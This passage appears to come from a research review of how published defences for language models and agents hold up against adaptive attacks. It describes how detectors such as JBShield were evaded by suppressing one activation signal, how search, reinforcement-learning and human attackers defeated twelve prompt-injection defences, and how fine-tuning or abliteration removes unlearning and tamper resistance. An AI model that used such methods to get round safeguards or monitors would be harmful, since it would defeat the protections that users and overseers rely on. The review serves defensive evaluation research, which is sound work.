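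AutoDojo's result is also less reassuring than it looks. Of the 17.5%, 14.7 points came from the four texts it started with, so six rounds of rewriting added fewer than three points. This could mean that the defence resists optimisation, or that six rounds are too few. The tests Russinovich lists as still missing include longer runs, wordings from outside his fixed set, and text optimised to have little of the direction in it, which is the counterpart of the steering-aware attack by Chen and colleagues. He did try one attack on the mechanism, which aimed to make the activations so large that a fixed subtraction would matter less. Making them 25% larger would have restored some attacks, but the best text he found increased them by only about 1%. He ran no adaptive tests on two of the five models in the study.

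### The independent re-test of JBShield

The people who built these three defences also designed the attacks on them. In contrast, two outside researchers, Derya and Sunar, attacked JBShield, whose detector and mitigation step both use directions in the activations.

The detector computes two signals from the activations at the prompt's last token. The toxic signal measures whether the prompt differs from harmless prompts in the way that harmful ones do. The jailbreak signal measures whether it differs from plain harmful prompts in the way that known jailbreaks do. The detector flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. The mitigation step strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal in the model's activations, to make the model more likely to refuse.

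According to Derya and Sunar, the original paper reported a 0% attack success rate for GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B, even with an objective modified to target the two signals. They say the paper didn't describe this objective in detail and no code for the attack was available, so they designed their own. Their attacker could read the model, the directions and the thresholds, and had up to 600 steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests.

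The researchers dropped GCG's fixed target reply and tried several goals based on activations instead. The table shows how many searches ended with a suffix, what share of those suffixes set off each signal, and how many both got past the detector and produced harmful output.

| What the search tries to lower | Suffixes found | Toxic signal on | Jailbreak signal on | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
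| Refusal | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6 |
| Jailbreak signal | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Both signals equally | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14 |
| Toxic signal | 94 | 0% | 100% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic signal | 88 | 0% | 100% | 47 |

Lowering one signal tended to raise the other, so attacking both together did poorly. But the detector flags a prompt only when both signals are present, so switching off either one gets past it. The jailbreak signal is easy to switch off, but the model then refuses anyway. Switching off the toxic signal gets past the detector and often produces a harmful answer.

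Derya and Sunar present the last row as their strongest attack, with an attack success rate of 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the mitigation step. These are percentages of the 88 suffixes found. Out of all 100 requests, the rates are 47% and 27%. The simpler attack on the toxic signal alone also succeeded against the detector 47 times, from 94 suffixes. They conclude that an attacker has to suppress refusal and evade the detector together, but these counts don't support that.

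Derya and Sunar's results refute the claim that JBShield stops adaptive suffix attacks. The researchers also recalibrated the defence with 10 to 50 example prompts of each kind and repeated the attack each time. The attack succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time against the detector and 26.4% to 38.0% of the time against the mitigation step, so an unlucky calibration can't explain the result. The successful searches were short, averaging about 40 steps. Derya and Sunar tested only one model.

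### The replacement detector

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless prompts and plain harmful prompts each have a typical pattern, and the suffixes that had beaten JBShield matched neither. The detector calculates the prompt's distance from each pattern, allowing for how much the 15 numbers normally vary together, and flags the prompt if it is too far from both. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 suffix attacks that Derya and Sunar had made against JBShield.

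Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can get past leading detectors that read activations. Derya and Sunar argue that their detector is harder to evade because an attacker must suppress refusal while keeping the activation pattern of a harmless prompt, and these goals conflict. They tested this with two attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector. The better attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, which they describe as 13 times the effort of the attack on JBShield.

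The factor of 13 seems to compare averages calculated in different ways. Twelve of the 100 searches against JBShield found no suffix, and by the study's rules each should have run for the full 600 steps. Those twelve alone would bring the average over all requests to 72 steps, so the reported 39.6 must leave them out. Including them gives about 107 steps per request, which means the new detector makes the attack about five times as long. The number of steps per successful attack rises much more, from about 230 to about 7,350, because so few attacks on the new detector succeed.

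There are also reasons to think that a better attack would succeed more often. Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the evasion term on 20 requests and chose the smallest, so the best weight may lie below the range they tried. The term may also have the wrong sign. In the printed formula, it shrinks as a prompt moves away from the harmless pattern. If the search minimises the formula, as it does elsewhere in the study, the term pushes prompts away from that pattern and makes evasion harder. This may be only a misprint, since other plus and minus signs in the study's formulas are hard to reconcile, but a real error in the attack would explain why the smallest weight did best.

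The 7% covers only attacks that add an optimised suffix. On existing jailbreaks, the detector missed 42% of the prompts written by PAIR and 28% of those from AutoDAN, another automated method. JBShield missed 23% and 3% respectively, though its developers had given it examples of each attack family. An attacker might do better with a fluent prompt than with a long suffix search. So far, only the new detector's designers have tested it against adaptive attacks, so the 7% has not been independently confirmed. The same was true of JBShield's 0% when its paper reported it.

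### Two defences that changed places

An adaptive test can also change which of two defences looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to treat a manipulated prompt like its clean version. Both methods used the same prompt pairs, on five models that reason step by step before answering.

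The output-level method trains the model to answer the manipulated prompt with the same reply, including the reasoning, that the original model gave to the clean one. Activation consistency training compares activations instead of replies, at the last few tokens before the model starts to write, usually about six. These tokens are the same in both prompts because they belong to the chat format. The loss is the sum of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over all layers and shared tokens, where *h*₀ is the original model's activation on the clean prompt and *h* is the trained model's activation on the manipulated one.

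On GPT-OSS-20B, the output-level method looked better in static tests of prompt injection. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against it and 29.6% of the time against activation consistency training. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model against each defended model. These adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output-level method and 37.0% of the time against activation consistency training.

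The two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't isolate the effect of adaptation. But the output-level method was ahead in the static tests overall, and the gap in the adaptive test is too large to be explained by the choice of its 108 examples. A developer who relied on the static tests would have picked the output-level method, which did worse against an attacker who adapts.

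The attacker didn't need to know how either defence worked. It learned from each defended model's replies over 1,200 training steps and about 19,200 attempts, then had eight tries at each example. Its modest goal was to make the reply start with a particular word, and it succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. Activation consistency training did better than the output-level method on four of the five models, although neither defence withstood the attack on one of the four, Gemma-4-E4B. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, the output-level method was more robust but lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

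Shah and colleagues didn't test gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed. When they trained the method against jailbreaks, its effect on the activations was close to adding a single direction. On Qwen3-8B, adding that direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them again. An attacker who can only write prompts can't subtract the direction, but an attacker with the weights could use gradients to search for a prompt that has the same effect, as GCG suffixes do when they suppress refusal.

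## What do re-tests of many defences at once show?

Defenders can dismiss a re-test of one defence by saying that the defence was weak. Re-tests by different groups are hard to compare because each group uses its own attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in a single study, using one set of attack methods. They released the study in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

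### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO are prompting defences. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO searches for a protective prompt that blocks a collection of known jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model by training, the last two on examples of injections. The four filters are Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, which are small published classifiers, and Model Armor, a Google product.

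The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a separate detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the input that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the input has probably overridden those instructions.

The researchers attacked each defence with the method they expected to work best. They used reinforcement learning against four defences and gave the attacker model the method section of each defence's paper. The other eight protect agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. The researchers tested these eight defences with an automated search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, and also in a human contest.

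| Type | Defence | Attack | Original or static result | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search, human | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt sandwiching | Search, human | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradient | Tuned to block known attacks | 98% and 96% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 3.8% and 9.8% on two models | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Near zero | Every case tried |
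| | Meta SecAlign | Search, human | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Search, human | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Search, human | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | Search, human | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | Search, human | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Almost no attacks missed | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | Search, human | 0% | 89% |

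In these rows, every defence tested by search ran on Gemini-2.5 Pro except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. With no defence, the static attack succeeded against Gemini-2.5 Pro 30% of the time and the search 100% of the time. Spotlighting, Model Armor and PromptGuard therefore hardly reduced even the static attack's success rate. The 1% that Nasr and colleagues quote for Spotlighting appears to come from a run on Meta SecAlign, which by itself lets only 5% of the static attacks through. A static test on a different model would have been enough to raise doubts about these three defences. The static test was more clearly misleading for PIGuard and MELON, which both stopped the static attack completely.

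PIGuard held up best against the search, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking a lot of text.

Nasr and colleagues attacked both Meta SecAlign and Llama-3.3-70B, the model its developers trained to make it, which allows a closer comparison. The training reduced the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries the search made before its first success rose from 14 to 37.

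On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly in a static test on that model. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Each figure comes from a single run, and Nasr and colleagues say the search varies a lot from run to run, so the defences may not have caused the drop. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

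### What secrecy was worth

The tests of MELON are a rare measurement of how much keeping a defence's design secret protects a system. Knowing how MELON worked raised the search's success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 76% to 95%. Without that knowledge, the search found by chance injections that worked in the real run but not in MELON's second run, where the model gets a dummy request to summarise the material. The informed attacker could write injections telling the model to behave differently when summarising.

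Secrecy therefore raised the attacker's failure rate from 5% to 24%. That would matter to an attacker who gets one attempt, but much less to one who can keep trying, because the uninformed search still received the system's response to each attempt. A developer who relied on secrecy here would still have been exposed to an attack that worked in about three cases out of four.

Data Sentinel's secret key also gave little protection. The attacker model did badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final attack did not interfere with the key. It redefined the user's task, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message classified it as spam or not spam instead. The detector did not flag this as a change of instructions.

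### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with a harmful action, and participants had to write text that would make an agent reading it take that action. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. Their attacks were therefore adaptive only in the weaker sense of responding to what the system did.

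Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. This compares the combined results of many people with a single search that Nasr and colleagues never restarted. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is strong evidence that people can beat the defences, but weaker evidence that a skilled person is much better than the search.

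The contest also ran each task without the defence, so success rates per submission can be compared. MELON lowered the rate on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Protect AI and PromptGuard, the rate was usually higher than with no defence. On one model, it was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, and the scoring probably distorted the rates. It rewarded short attacks, which gave participants a reason to keep shortening and resubmitting attacks that already worked. Three of the defended systems have published rates of 0.0%. If people beat every challenge, as claimed, these must be very small rates rounded down.

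### Eight defences under gradient attack

Earlier in 2025, a smaller study had reached a similar result with different attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. It used 100 cases drawn at random from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections hidden in tool results. Half of the attacks aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half at stealing the user's data.

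The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and added an optimised string to the injected instruction. Zhan and colleagues matched the search to the defence:

- They used ordinary GCG, aimed at making the agent call the attacker's tool, against four defences: a warning in the prompt, delimiters around untrusted text, sandwiching and training on failed attacks.
- Against two detectors, they used a joint objective that also lowered the detector's suspicion.
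- Against a perplexity filter, they used a version of AutoDAN that writes readable text.
- Against paraphrasing, they optimised one string to control the agent and another to make the paraphraser reproduce the attack.

Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. Without a defence or an optimised string, the injections had succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Training on failed attacks had cut the rate for the Vicuna agent to 12%.

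For two of the defences, strings adapted to the defence can also be compared with strings optimised for an undefended agent. Against the perplexity filter, adaptation raised the success rate from 24% to 76% on Vicuna and from 22% to 61% on Llama. Against paraphrasing, it raised the rate from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

One of the detectors was Protect AI's classifier, which Nasr and colleagues later attacked by search. It caught 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. Two different methods therefore got past the same classifier: the adapted attacks used its gradients, while the later search used only its scores and verdicts.

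The attacks were weakest at stealing data, which takes two steps. Averaged over the defences, they caused direct harm in 90% of cases on Vicuna and 87% on Llama, but completed the theft in only 68% and 57%. Zhan and colleagues optimised the attack strings only for the agent's first action, so an attack designed for both steps would probably do better. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

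### How far the results reach

Neither study took a random sample of defences. Nasr and colleagues chose which twelve to attack, so their success against all of them doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks, had helped to develop StruQ, so not everyone on the team was an outsider with an interest in breaking the defences.

The researchers left out the defences most likely to survive, CaMeL and similar systems, which plan an agent's actions before reading any untrusted text. They skipped these because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The team adds that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, and recommends testing them on tasks where the agent's actions have to depend on what it reads.

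Both groups mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a company would usually combine several. Zhan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem, and they also tested some pairs of defences by running the external ones on Meta SecAlign. The search succeeded 64% of the time against Meta SecAlign with PIGuard, 82% with Model Armor and 84% with MELON. It had succeeded 61% of the time against PIGuard on plain Llama-3.3-70B, so Meta SecAlign's extra training did not lower the success rate, though it raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93. These combinations are still much simpler than a commercial system that can also suspend accounts.

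Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by their results, because they followed each original paper's test where they could, so the tests differed. They say they aimed to show that current evaluations mislead, and that filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers. They allowed attackers a lot of computing power, but this matters less for the search attacks. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the median successful one needed between 13 and 110. The reinforcement-learning attacks required training a model, so their success rates are less informative about what an attacker with few resources could do.

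### Restricting what an agent may do

All the defences in both studies try to stop a model from being misled, or to detect that it has been. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be misled and limits what it can then do. This helps only with agents, because a jailbroken chatbot does its harm through text, which such limits don't cover.

In CaMeL, one model sees the user's request and writes a program that says which tools to call and in what order. A second model extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot call tools. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address given in a file, an injection in the file can't add a step that deletes the user's email, because the program is already written. The injection can still supply a different address, so CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each tool call. Progent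 is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and can update as the agent works.

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes Progent's rules by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

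| Group of tasks | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% probably because the adaptive attack was weaker. Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording may have persuaded the agent less often. The fall therefore doesn't show that Progent is stronger against adaptive attackers. An attacker who knew both attacks would use the better one for each group of tasks and succeed 4.8% of the time on average. The workspace tasks add nothing to the test because the small model didn't follow injections there anyway.

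The averages come from three runs and vary little, but the runs repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned off, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

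Better evidence comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who tested ten defences on five models with AutoDojo, the rewriting attack that Russinovich used against CounterSteer. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. It raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against Progent it succeeded 7.7% of the time. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it lowered performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent lowered that performance by at most 7 percentage points.

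The difference was largest when the user asked the agent to follow instructions in outside material, such as an online to-do list. An injection can then look like one more item on the list. AutoDojo succeeded on 46% to 54% of such tasks against three filters, but on no more than 11% against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict the agent's actions. For many of these requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information, which stops the attacker but presumably also prevents the agent from doing much of what the user asked for.

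AutoDojo is still a fairly weak test. Its attacker doesn't know which defence is running, learns only whether an attack succeeded, and has six rounds to improve the attack. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against Protect AI's filter 15.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded between 81% and 94% of the time on other models. AutoDojo may therefore also underestimate what a determined attacker could do to Progent. Four of AutoDojo's six researchers also developed ROPE, so they have a stake in this kind of defence.

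*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a re-run of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent became much less useful. In two trials without the checks, even the separation between CaMeL's two models failed. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a program that turned each instruction into a tool call.

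CaMeL can also fail when text passes between agents and the record of where it came from gets lost. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), each agent has CaMeL's protection. One agent reads a poisoned database and correctly treats the contents as untrusted, as does the agent that coordinates the work. But when the text reaches a third agent, which handles email, that agent's planning model reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker.

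Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and describes two attacks that still work, one using a fake cookie notice and the other a manipulated image that misleads the models checking the screen. Both attacks change what the agent sees as it carries out its plan, without changing the plan itself.

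*INFUSE* (October 2026) reported the least favourable results so far. It compared each of two defences, Progent and a CaMeL-style control, against no defence on five models, with 200 cases per comparison. Neither defence clearly reduced attack success, and Progent lowered usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where usefulness was measured. The study limits this conclusion to its own versions of the defences, which work at the command-shell level. Rules about tools may have little effect there, because a single tool can run almost any command.

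Restricting actions is the best-supported defence against prompt injection among those tested, but the evidence supports it only where someone can write rules that separate the user's task from the attacker's. None of these tests attacked CaMeL or Progent with both full knowledge of the defence and a search as strong as the one Nasr and colleagues ran against eight of the twelve defences they tested.

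### When the attacker can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them. Two kinds of defence are meant to withstand such changes. Unlearning is intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and tamper-resistant training is intended to make its safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning (further training).

Unlearning did badly in early re-tests. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous material. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU-treated model's hazardous abilities in 2024 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning, like ordinary safety training, mostly hides knowledge. Ten examples on other subjects can't have taught the model what it had supposedly unlearned, so that knowledge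 must still have been in the weights.

Later studies found the same weakness in other methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a small Llama model, reducing its accuracy on the target facts to zero. Fine-tuning the model on 10% or 30% of those facts brought back much of the rest. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on related material weakened unlearning more than using unrelated material did, so a test that uses only harmless, unrelated text can make unlearning look more durable than it is.

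*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and reports that neither it nor any earlier method in the comparison withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. Repeating the unlearning step after fine-tuning restored some of the effect. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but it doesn't help once an attacker has a copy of the weights.

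Tamper-resistant training has a similar history. TAR, one of the best-known methods, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. In work begun in 2024, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack defeated it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and similar defences against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One of these, abliteration, removes the refusal direction from the weights. TAR's developers had assumed that an attacker would need fine-tuning to introduce harmful abilities, so their threat model didn't include this much simpler attack.

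In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, covering 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. They included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, among them ones trained with TAR and with circuit breakers, and used the weights the original developers had released. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings, such as how fast to train. They accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model may agree to requests without being able to help with them. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

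The search over settings probably explains part of the gap between these results and the original claims, because a defence that resists one training speed for a very long time may fail quickly at another. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them.

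A more promising approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Models trained this way in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier study had tested. An attacker has less to recover from such models, but can still teach them the missing material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

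## Why do published defence claims often lack adaptive attacks?

The attacks that broke these defences were often simple, and the developers could have run many of them before publishing. Nasr and colleagues write that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and they consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. They cite eight works that relied on fixed sets of known prompts, but give no overall count.

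### How common the gap is

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on language-model defences include an adaptive attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that most evaluations assume a fixed attack strategy, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) says that most use static attack sets, but neither gives a figure. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still described adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as "limited in scope".

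The existing counts for language models don't measure how often defence papers omit adaptive attacks. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tallies common errors in research on language models and security, but a missing adaptive attack isn't among the five most frequent, which include data leakage and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged jailbreaks by success rate alone.

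The closest count of how often defence papers consider adaptive attackers comes from research on backdoors. An attacker implants a backdoor during training, and the model then misbehaves only when its input contains a chosen pattern. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

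They nevertheless write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test such defences against attackers who know about them, which the count contradicts. Narisetty and colleagues similarly overstate the gap. They claim in their abstract that every defence in Progent's class has been tested only on static benchmarks, but later describe an adaptive attack that Progent's own developers ran. Sweeping claims about the gap, including those about language models, therefore deserve some caution.

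The 58% figure may not apply to language models either, because most backdoor defences protect image classifiers. The share can also change quickly, as it did for defences against adversarial images between 2017 and 2020.

### Three shortfalls

Some papers include no adaptive attack. The developers of Meta SecAlign, for instance, reported a 2% attack success rate (ASR) on a static benchmark, but a later search-based attack reached 96%. The usual difference may be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack against each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for static attacks, about half the 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

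In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, attacker models succeeded 0–1% of the time with their first message and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. Part of that increase could come from the extra attempts alone, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success.

Other papers use a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that several of the defences it examines had originally been tested only against a gradient search for suffixes, which did not have to be fluent. The paper instead used a search for fluent text that also targets the quantity each defence computes.

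A third group of papers uses adaptive attacks that are too weak to be informative. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defence that compares incoming prompts with a store of known jailbreaks. In its adaptive test, a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until they no longer resembled the stored ones. Only 1.4% of the reworded prompts worked, compared with 4.9% of the originals.

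The search stopped as soon as a prompt looked different enough and never checked whether it still worked. An attacker who knew the defence would have kept the original wording wherever it did better, so a competent adaptive attack should not score below the static one. The experiment does support the developers' narrow conclusion that making a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks is not enough to make it a better jailbreak.

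AutoDojo also scored below the static attack in a few cases, but for a different reason. Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from the ones the search started with, so AutoDojo couldn't reuse one that already worked.

Adaptive attacks can also be given too few rounds of refinement. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) first tests its guard for AI agents on attacks built before the guard was finished. An appendix then lets the attacker adapt to the finished guard, with the same budget it had against the unguarded agent. The guard cut the attack success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for another type of attack. The equal budgets make this a fair comparison, but the attacker had only three rounds of refinement, and the 8.3% might rise with more.

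Developers can test a defence against many variations of an attack and still miss one that exposes a weakness. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct private training data, such as a face. The developers of NegLS, a defence against model inversion, varied the attack's loss function, learning rate and starting points. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that combining a higher learning rate with a particular loss function exposed a weakness, and that the developers hadn't tried this combination.

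Even a weak adaptive attack is informative when it succeeds. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker uses no gradients or special expertise and only leaves out a string that the defence looks for, yet the attack showed that the static results were much too favourable. According to the paper, this attack does not establish the worst case.

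### Cost and the lack of a standard attack

Testers have good reason to complain about how much compute it takes to attack language models. GCG usually runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix, so a benchmark of 200 requests, each with its own suffix, takes 51.2 million queries. An attack on an image classifier might take 1,000 steps with one gradient computation each, usually on a much smaller network.

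The computing time is less daunting. At the 1.3 seconds per step that Geisler and colleagues measured on one high-end graphics processor, 200 suffixes take about 36 hours. But testers rarely get an adaptive attack right on the first run. Trying five penalty weights on four models would take about 30 days on that processor, and a smoothing defence with ten copies could make it ten times as long. Human testers are expensive too, judging by the $20,000 in prizes for the human contest.

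The number of queries an adaptive attack needs can be calculated, but the claim that limited resources stop authors from testing is an inference. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* documents at least one case where they did prevent a test, although the testers weren't the defence's developers. It reports that one of its defences could not be attacked adaptively within the study's budget. But Derya and Sunar's successful searches against JBShield averaged only about 40 steps. Attacks on image classifiers already took little compute in 2017, when almost nobody tested image defences adaptively, so limited resources can't be the whole explanation.

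Nasr and colleagues think the lack of an effective automatic attack for text is a more important reason. For images, simple gradient attacks that needed little computation broke defences more reliably than people could. Researchers later combined several attacks into a standard set that needs no tuning. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which traces this history, the same correction "is arriving" for language models.

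Attacks on text still need a lot of tuning. COLD, for example, requires choosing weights for three loss terms as well as a batch size, a step size and a noise schedule. The available code can also be faulty. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found bugs in how existing tools handle tokens, chat formats and batches of replies, and reports that fixing them improved attack success by up to 28%. An author who downloads a standard attack may therefore underestimate how well it works.

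These difficulties are well documented, but the claim that they lead authors to use fixed prompts instead is an inference. A standard attack would solve only part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen image defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, though AI agents may now make this possible. A reliable standard attack would give authors who now test only fixed prompts something better to run, but it might also encourage them to run it without adapting it to their defence.

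Fixed benchmarks also make results comparable. A paper can put its defence in a table beside five earlier ones tested on the same prompts, but an attack designed for one defence doesn't allow this comparison. Old attacks stay in use for a long time. Abad and colleagues found that none of the five attacks used most often in backdoor papers was newer than 2021, though this is a neighbouring field and the finding doesn't show why researchers chose those attacks. Shared tools are starting to make adaptive testing more convenient. *PIArena* (2026), for example, lets researchers plug prompt-injection attacks and defences into one platform, and includes an attack that rewrites injections in response to the defence.

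### Authors, reviewers and skill

Researchers who test their defence properly have to try to break it, and if they succeed they may have nothing to publish. This can fill the literature with weak tests even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence. Fifty teams test theirs thoroughly, and five defences survive. The other fifty run a weak test that every defence passes. If teams publish only the defences that survived, 55 papers appear, and 50 of them (91%) rely on a weak test, although half the teams tested properly.

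This argument would be hard to check, because researchers seldom report the defences they broke and abandoned. The limited evidence available shows little sign of bad faith. All thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues studied shared their code, publicly or on request.

Reviewers could demand better tests, but the defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose had all passed review at leading conferences with adaptive tests that were too weak. In the backdoor survey, 67% of papers at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. Security reviewers may ask for such tests more often, but chance could explain the gap because the survey's table lists only 48 security papers and 133 AI papers. The history of image defences is better evidence that expectations matter, because Tramèr and colleagues credit guidelines and other efforts by researchers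 for the rise in adaptive testing after 2017.

Skilled attackers may also be scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes red-teaming as dependent on skill and often not rigorous, but doesn't measure how many people have the skill. Many of the re-tests share authors, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote five of those described in earlier sections. This overlap could reflect a shortage of skilled attackers, or few researchers wanting to spend time breaking other people's defences.

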